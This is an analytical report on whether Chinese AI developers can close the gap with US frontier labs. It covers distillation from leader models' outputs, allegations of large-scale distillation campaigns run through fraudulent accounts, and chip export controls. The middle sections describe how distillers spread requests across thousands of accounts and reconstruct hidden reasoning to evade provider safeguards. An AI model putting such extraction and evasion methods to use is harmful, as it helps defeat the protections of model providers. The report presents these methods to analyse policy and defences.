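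Epoch AI also looks at research on spillovers in other industries. In one study, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10 percent. That benefit is far smaller than the equivalent of ten times the compute, though the comparison is loose because market value doesn't measure technical progress.

Some techniques also help rich developers more than poor ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A developer that trains larger models therefore gains more from the same published idea. They estimate that two changes of this kind produced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that they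 could account for. However, their experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of models in actual use.

Distillation favours followers, and Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Epoch is therefore tentatively pessimistic about developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could prove Epoch wrong, although a company with plenty of compute developed reasoning models.

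The compute gap may also be larger than tenfold. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A hundredfold gap would double the 2.1-year lag in the example to 4.2 years.

### Scarcity and the number of Chinese developers

The opposing argument is that a shortage of compute forces followers to use it more efficiently. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, largely out of necessity. Chinese labs rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot has redesigned attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, to let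 a model handle a million tokens at once with far less compute and memory. It also stores the parameters of one of its Kimi models as 4-bit numbers, which makes the model much cheaper to run.

A small developer may also have more reason to take risks. Trying an unusual design in a training run many times larger costs many times more if it fails, so a large company may prefer methods it knows will work. Epoch AI accepts this point but thinks the leaders' ability to run more experiments probably matters more.

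The measurements so far don't suggest that scarcity is the main source of efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft, which has far more money, used it about 60 times as efficiently. These figures come from one benchmark, and Microsoft's lead may partly reflect its focus on small models trained on synthetic data. Still, a company can evidently learn to use chips efficiently without being short of them.

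Another reason to expect followers to catch up is that there are so many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American companies at the frontier but dozens of Chinese ones that make competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, LongCat was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This ranking doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier, because popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, and Epoch AI notes that most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

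The number of developers matters because only one of them has to succeed. If each of 12 labs independently has a 10 percent chance of a major breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 percent. With three labs at 25 percent each, it is 58 percent. But the Chinese labs divide a limited supply of chips, and each lab's chance falls as its share shrinks.

Followers can partly make up for having less research compute by sharing their results. Ten labs that each have a tenth of the leader's research compute, and publish everything they find, can together run as many experiments as the leader, apart from those they duplicate. However, none of them has enough compute for the leader's largest training run, and the leader can read their papers too. Open publication therefore helps followers catch up the most when it reveals something the leader had already discovered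 and kept secret.

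## How followers learn from a leader's own outputs

Published research helps both leaders and followers. Distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers, helps followers more, because a leader has much less to gain from a weaker model's answers.

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In a method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible output. A company can do this with its own models, but its customers normally can't, because they see only the text a model produces. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that today's practice is better described as training on synthetic data, or data that a model has generated.

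Learning from text alone takes more examples. Suppose the teacher gives one next word a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. With the full probabilities, training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(0.8 × log q₁ + 0.2 × log q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the student's probabilities for the two words. The quantity is smallest when they match the teacher's 80 and 20 percent, so one example is enough to convey the exact split. With text alone, the follower sees only which word the teacher wrote. To approach the same split, the student needs many examples, in which the first word appears about four times as often as the second.

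### From answers to training data

A follower starts by choosing a skill, such as fixing software, and writing many prompts that call for it. It collects the answers the leader's model gives and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code against tests. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers. That model must already have broad knowledge of language and facts, because answers about fixing software can't teach all of that.

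Reuters describes several such projects in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Once a team has paid for an answer, it can train any number of models on it.

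The leader's model can also produce other kinds of training material. Researchers from the same university and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams. A strong model can write problems for a weaker one to practise on, or grade its attempts. Grades can be especially valuable because they can replace the reward model a developer would otherwise train from people's ratings.

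### What R1 passed on to smaller models

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Because R1 was its own model, DeepSeek could include R1's full reasoning as well as its final answers.

The table gives the scores as Epoch AI lists them. AIME is a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, and MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

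| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability on all three tests while using well under half as many parameters per token. For smaller models, the results depend heavily on the test. The smallest kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, and it did little better than guessing on GPQA. Someone who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability it kept.

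Epoch AI also estimated how much pre-training compute a model would have needed to reach the same scores without distillation. (Pre-training is the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of text.) Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. This large difference suggests that neither figure is a good guide to how much compute distillation saves across a model's abilities as a whole.

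### A several-fold saving

For broader abilities, Epoch AI relies on weaker evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it can't have contributed more than a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. A saving in tokens or parameters isn't necessarily an equal saving in compute, so Epoch presents its estimate of a several-fold saving as a guess.

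If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, even a threefold saving from distillation would roughly halve its lag. When the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the follower is a year behind without distillation. Cutting the compute it needs to a third leaves a gap of about 3.3-fold, or a lag of a little over six months. When costs fall only threefold a year, the same saving reduces the lag from 25 months to 13.

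This calculation assumes that the follower copies the leader's abilities broadly. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may instead be "benchmaxxed", or tuned to do well on particular tests. A follower chooses which answers to collect and has an obvious reason to collect answers to questions like those on well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, which a small model has less room to store. A customer whose work looks nothing like the benchmarks may therefore find the follower further behind than it is on the benchmarks.

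### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A developer at the American AI company Zyphra, which also distils from other models, explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data is mostly a starting point. The large gains come afterwards, from training that rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

The starting point matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 6 percent, so there is usually no success to reward. If distillation first raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 99.9 percent. The model can then improve through its own attempts, possibly beyond the examples used in distillation.

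Epoch AI, drawing on Lambert, thinks followers will probably have to run this stage themselves if they want models that reason well across many kinds of work. They need simulated tasks to train on and a lot of compute, which they lack. Using a leader's model to write problems and grade answers can reduce the work of preparing this training, but the follower's own model still has to attempt the problems.

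### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Accusations that Chinese developers distil American models without permission go back to at least 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service that year. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that OpenAI had sent it a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation.

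Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, gave the most detailed figures. Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Accused developer | Alleged exchanges | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
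| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, in Moonshot's case partly by matching them to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because the records are Anthropic's own. The company also has a stake, since it competes with the accused developers and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the developers' progress gives the false impression that those limits are ineffective.

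If an exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek itself would have collected only 1.5 billion. The number of tokens is a poor measure of their value, though, because a grade from the leader's model may be only a few words long and still steer a long training run.

None of these figures measures what the developers gained. Jacob Klein of Anthropic called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts* (Fox News), but the company couldn't put a precise number on it. According to a letter reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign, with over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or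 about 640,000 a day.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies go further than Anthropic and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

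The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have added fairly little, since even 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million at $15 per million tokens. The larger omission is the research the leader paid for to make its model's answers good.

The agencies' advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both models came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, though OpenAI released that model for anyone to download.

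In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees received classified briefings but also relied on the September advisory, so their conclusion is only partly independent of it.

China rejects the accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory's claims a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. This account comes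 from an American official who spoke to Reuters, and the Chinese side might describe the talks differently.

Both governments accept some distillation. LawAI points out that Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The practice isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. The dispute is mainly about the scale of the copying and the use of false accounts.

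### The main reason or one factor

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan (2026) similarly told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious, but that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise the Chinese labs' published innovations as genuine.

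Epoch's guess is consistent with both positions. The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so a threefold saving covers just under half of a tenfold gap. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor in catching up even if other causes together account for more than half. If the true saving were only twofold, distillation would cover less than a third of the gap.

Outsiders have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on outputs of OpenAI's models to training on outputs of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this comparison, and a shared style is weak evidence of shared ability. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor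 did with Composer.

The evidence supports a fairly large role for distillation, especially in coding and tool use, which Anthropic says the developers targeted, but not the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without the leader's outputs and comparing the results on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why copying can't overtake the leader by itself

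A leader's answers show only what its model can already do. A follower can improve on the average answer by training on only the best ones, and it can learn coding from one leader and mathematics from another. The resulting model may be better overall than either leader, but copying alone cannot make it better at any subject than the best leader in that subject.

Copying a model from its outputs also takes time. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in March. The follower spends a month collecting answers and two months training, then releases its own model in June. That is three months after the leader's release and five months after the leader could first use the model privately. Faster copying can reduce the three months, but not the two months when only the leader had access.

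Followers can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately after its release. Anthropic alleges that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

To overtake the leader, a follower has to add something the leader doesn't have, such as a better training method. Distillation can help, because a follower that starts close to the frontier needs a smaller advance to pass it. But the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on o1's answers cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

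### Hiding the reasoning or closing the door

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it. Although OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, a follower can have its own model attempt a problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the leader's answer, and train on the reasoning in those. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such explanations may differ from how the model reached its answers, but they can still be useful for training.

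Companies also watch for suspicious use, such as large volumes of repetitive requests or accounts that seem to work together. Resellers spread requests across many accounts, and Anthropic's figures imply an average of only about 700 exchanges per account, so a simple limit on each account would miss much of the activity. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it.

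Keeping the strongest models private, or selling them only to selected customers, would be more effective. In the earlier example, a follower that lost a threefold saving would go from six months behind to a year behind. The leader would give up revenue, and the follower could probably replace part of what it lost. The Zyphra developer suspects that Chinese labs distil mainly because it is far cheaper than paying experts to write data, and thinks China has plenty of experts who could do it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the labs would be set back only temporarily, and that the setback would be worst for independent labs that lack the data of companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi.

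Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so followers could also learn from them. Once one follower has copied a skill from the leader and released its model openly, the others can learn the skill from that model even if the leader stops selling access.

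## How companies and governments try to slow followers

A leader has some control over how fast it loses its lead. It can publish less, keep a model for its own staff, or sell it only to chosen customers. Governments can also restrict access to the chips that followers need.

### What a company gives up by holding back

Secrecy about methods costs a company little revenue, because customers don't pay for research papers. But it may not delay followers for long. A university team imitated AlphaFold 2 within eight months, before DeepMind had published its method. Secrecy also does little to stop employees who leave from taking their knowledge of the methods with them.

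Holding back a finished model can cost more. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month above its running costs, and a rival working independently will match it in eight months. The leader earns $4 billion before the rival catches up if it sells the model immediately, but $3 billion if it waits two months. If the rival can only catch up by copying the model's answers, which takes five months, the leader gets five months of exclusive sales whenever it releases the model, so waiting delays the income without reducing it.

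In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at discovering them. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

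Anthropic said the restriction was meant to protect software, but for two months it also kept followers from training on the model's answers or using the model to help with their own research. They could still copy Anthropic's older models, and they knew from the announcement that the capability was achievable. The cost to Anthropic is hard to see in its accounts, because its revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included most of the restriction. Revenue might have grown faster with the better model on sale, but compute was scarce and Anthropic may have struggled to serve many more customers.

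This kind of restriction works only if no other company releases a comparable model. If OpenAI or Google had released one in May, followers could have learned from that model instead. Each frontier company can also win customers by selling first, so holding back is easiest for a company that is already well ahead.

A company can also keep selling a model while making it harder to copy. Zhipu AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is one person's account of one model, but it suggests that the safeguards slow followers.

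### Why chip controls take years to work

The United States has progressively tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls.

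A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and it has to make its final training run smaller or spread it over more months. Serving customers takes chips from both. Suppose a follower has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 to serve customers and 70,000 for research. If its customers double their use and it can't buy more chips, it has only 40,000 left for research. It can turn customers away instead, but then it loses revenue and data.

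Another way around chip controls is to release a model's parameters, so that other companies can run it on their own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. Chip controls therefore limit research on new Chinese models more than they limit how widely people use existing ones.

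A control on chip sales affects research gradually, because the follower keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a follower with 100,000 chips planned to double its stock every year, and a control cuts each year's planned purchases in half. After one year it has 150,000 chips instead of 200,000, a shortfall of 25 percent, which grows to 38 percent after two years and 44 percent after three. The effect is delayed further because training a model takes months and a follower that expects a control can stockpile chips beforehand. A strong Chinese model released soon after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule has failed.

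The first controls also had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how BIS relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data with one another. Manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

### How large the compute gap is

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, starts from a ratio of about six. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which should include what they rent abroad.

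Other measures give much smaller ratios. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3. But these totals include data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt of older chips does far less computing than a gigawatt of new ones.

National totals can also hide larger gaps between companies, because dozens of Chinese developers divide their country's supply.

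Export controls don't explain all of the gap. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, even with Chinese capital spending forecast to double in 2026 to $139 billion. If firms in both countries paid the same prices for the same chips, that difference in spending alone would produce a five- to sevenfold gap. Chan also told Congress that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. The two shortages are hard to separate, though, because firms have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy.

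China's own chips add little computing power so far. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate, and American officials expected no more than about 200,000. Even at those volumes, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

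Huawei's share falls in this projection because Nvidia's output grows faster. If Huawei's chips didn't improve, the figures would imply that Nvidia's output grows about twelvefold in two years. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips Google designs for itself.

Chinese chipmakers look much stronger at home. They had 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, against Nvidia's 55 percent, according to industry figures in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. This is consistent with Huawei's small share of world output, because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. eWeek adds that Chinese chips are more likely to compete in running finished models than in training new ones.

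### The rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a Malaysia-based company. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House of Representatives twice passed a bill to restrict such access. The first version stalled in the Senate, and the second met resistance from industry groups and foreign governments.

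The administration then acted without Congress, through a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule keeps companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant compute to a company that is headquartered in China or whose parent is.

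"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of at least a million in 2025. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

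Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to its average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The lag would grow further if less compute also made each new model weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip limits and the distillation crackdown together could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

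Businesses reacted to the rule within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Some Asian data centres approached American customers instead. If those customers take the chips, the rule will widen the gap by adding to American companies' computing power as well as reducing that of Chinese companies.

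### Smuggled chips and other ways around the rules

Renting was easier, but many restricted chips have also reached China itself. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up there despite the restrictions. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, more than even the generous estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

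Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The prices are more suspicious, because servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They can't identify the chips from customs data, though, and licensed sales could account for some of them.

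There is also some direct evidence, on a much smaller scale. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 banned chips through systems linked to China Telecom's network.

The new rule may make smuggling harder by requiring licences for exports to the countries that many of the chips pass through. On 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill before Congress as an attempt to bring some of this access under export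 controls.

Chinese developers can also try to get more out of the chips they have. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three to four times that size. The design could partly make up for the delay to GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, at least until American developers adopt it too.

### Changes in American policy

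American policy has also loosened at times. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, including controls on the parameters of some AI models. It also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but later adopted a policy of licensing sales of the more powerful H200 there.

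Such exceptions can matter a great deal. IFP, a Washington think tank, analysed a proposal to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips. It estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would have cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from the best chips available to American companies. IFP also warns that when chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one fewer for buyers elsewhere. If the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100, moving 50 units from American to Chinese buyers reduces the American advantage from 7 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1.

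### Whether controls preserve a lead or speed up self-sufficiency

Supporters of controls argue that China can't replace American chips soon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't move beyond the older 7-nanometre chipmaking process because the United States and its allies also restrict the equipment it would need. Anthropic and others add that the United States has only a short time to use its compute lead before AI can build its own successors. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of frontier development, and Rhodium Group explains that, on this view, America can risk slowing down only if controls slow China as well.

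Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reply that controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States loses the leverage it gets from selling chips to China. Chinese buyers who can't rely on Nvidia order more from domestic suppliers, which eWeek notes gives those suppliers more production volume and engineering feedback. SMIC has already exceeded expectations once. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the limit American controls had aimed to set.

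But more orders help only if Chinese factories can fill them. If SMIC's equipment limits how many good chips it can make, extra demand will increase output slowly. Beijing also wants to replace American chips whether or not Washington sells them, so selling more might not keep China dependent for long.

Rhodium's projections show how much depends on this dispute. The table gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030.

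| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and rental through approved American companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap whether that production grows quickly or slowly. The best case for opponents of the controls is that strict enforcement causes the fast growth and production would otherwise have grown slowly. The ratio is then 5 to 1 under both policies, and the United States has given up chip sales without gaining a larger lead. So in these projections, controls never leave America with a smaller compute lead in 2030. They could do so later, when a China with its own chip industry would no longer be vulnerable to them. Rhodium expects American policy to fall somewhere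 between the two.

The difference is clearer in 2027, when the gap reaches 12 to 1 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 under the looser policy. By the earlier formula for the lag, strict enforcement would put China about three months further behind if the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, or about six months if it falls threefold. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that controls might give America time but argues that it would do more for its lead by keeping foreign talent and investing in education and research. That advice assumes a long contest. If AI takes over most AI research within a few years, a few extra months in 2027 could matter more than a larger compute lead in 2030.

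## When feedback outweighs diffusion: what the economic models say

Leaks, copying and chip controls affect how fast a lead shrinks, while revenue, user data and automated research affect how fast it can grow. Economists studied such forces long before modern AI, mostly in models of two firms racing for an innovation. In 2026 RAND applied similar reasoning to whole economies that use advanced AI. In its model, a lead can keep growing even when knowledge leaks, but the main numerical results depend heavily on assumptions about self-improving technology.

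### Why a leader may try harder

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will outspend a challenger to patent a new product first. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year. If a challenger patents a competing product, the monopolist's profit falls to $40 million and the challenger earns $30 million. The patent is therefore worth $30 million a year to the challenger but $60 million to the monopolist, which earns $100 million instead of $40 million if it wins. The argument holds whenever competition lowers the firms' combined profit, here from $100 million to $70 million.

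Keeping a lead through preemptive patenting also requires a predictable race, in which the firm that spends more is sure to win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that in models like this, an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader act as a monopolist and still keep its rival out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, adds the condition that firms can't sell their patents. If they can, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, since it can sell the patent to the monopolist afterwards.

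Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied a longer contest in which two firms keep choosing how hard to work. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits minus the cost of their efforts. Suppose each firm earns 4 when they are level. A firm one step ahead earns 7 and its rival 2, and a firm two steps ahead earns 11 and its rival 1. A leader one step ahead has 7 at stake, because it will earn 11 if it pulls away and 4 if the follower catches up. The follower has only 3 at stake, because it will earn 4 if it catches up and 1 if it falls further behind. The leader has more reason to work because combined profit is 12 when the gap is two steps and 8 when the firms are level.

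Budd and colleagues found that effort costs can lead the follower to work harder than the leader, even when every other effect favours the leader.

*Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) explains why many different models predict that leaders invest more. A firm that sells more gains more from any improvement. If a better algorithm saves $0.10 per million tokens, it saves $2 billion for a company that serves 20 quadrillion tokens and $0.5 billion for one that serves 5 quadrillion. The leader will invest more if being ahead makes further investment more valuable, being behind makes it less valuable, each firm's investment discourages the other's, and improvements don't cost the leader much more than they cost the follower.

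The last condition fails once the leader has used up the easy improvements. The result can also fail when more than two firms compete and they plan far ahead, because each may then invest partly to influence what the others do later. Athey and Schmutzler note that followers have taken the lead in semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft.

Even a leader that always invests more can lose most of its advantage if old investments quickly lose their value. Suppose a leader starts with 100 units of knowledge and a follower with 20. Half of each firm's knowledge becomes obsolete every year, while the leader adds 12 units a year and the follower adds 10. The leader eventually settles at 24 units and the follower at 20, so the leader's advantage falls from fivefold to 1.2-fold. AI developers are in a similar position, because new models replace old ones within months.

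### Why a follower may leap ahead

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) dropped the assumption that the firm that spends more is sure to win the patent. If spending only improves a firm's chances, the established firm invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopoly is much less of a concern than Gilbert and Newbery's result suggested.

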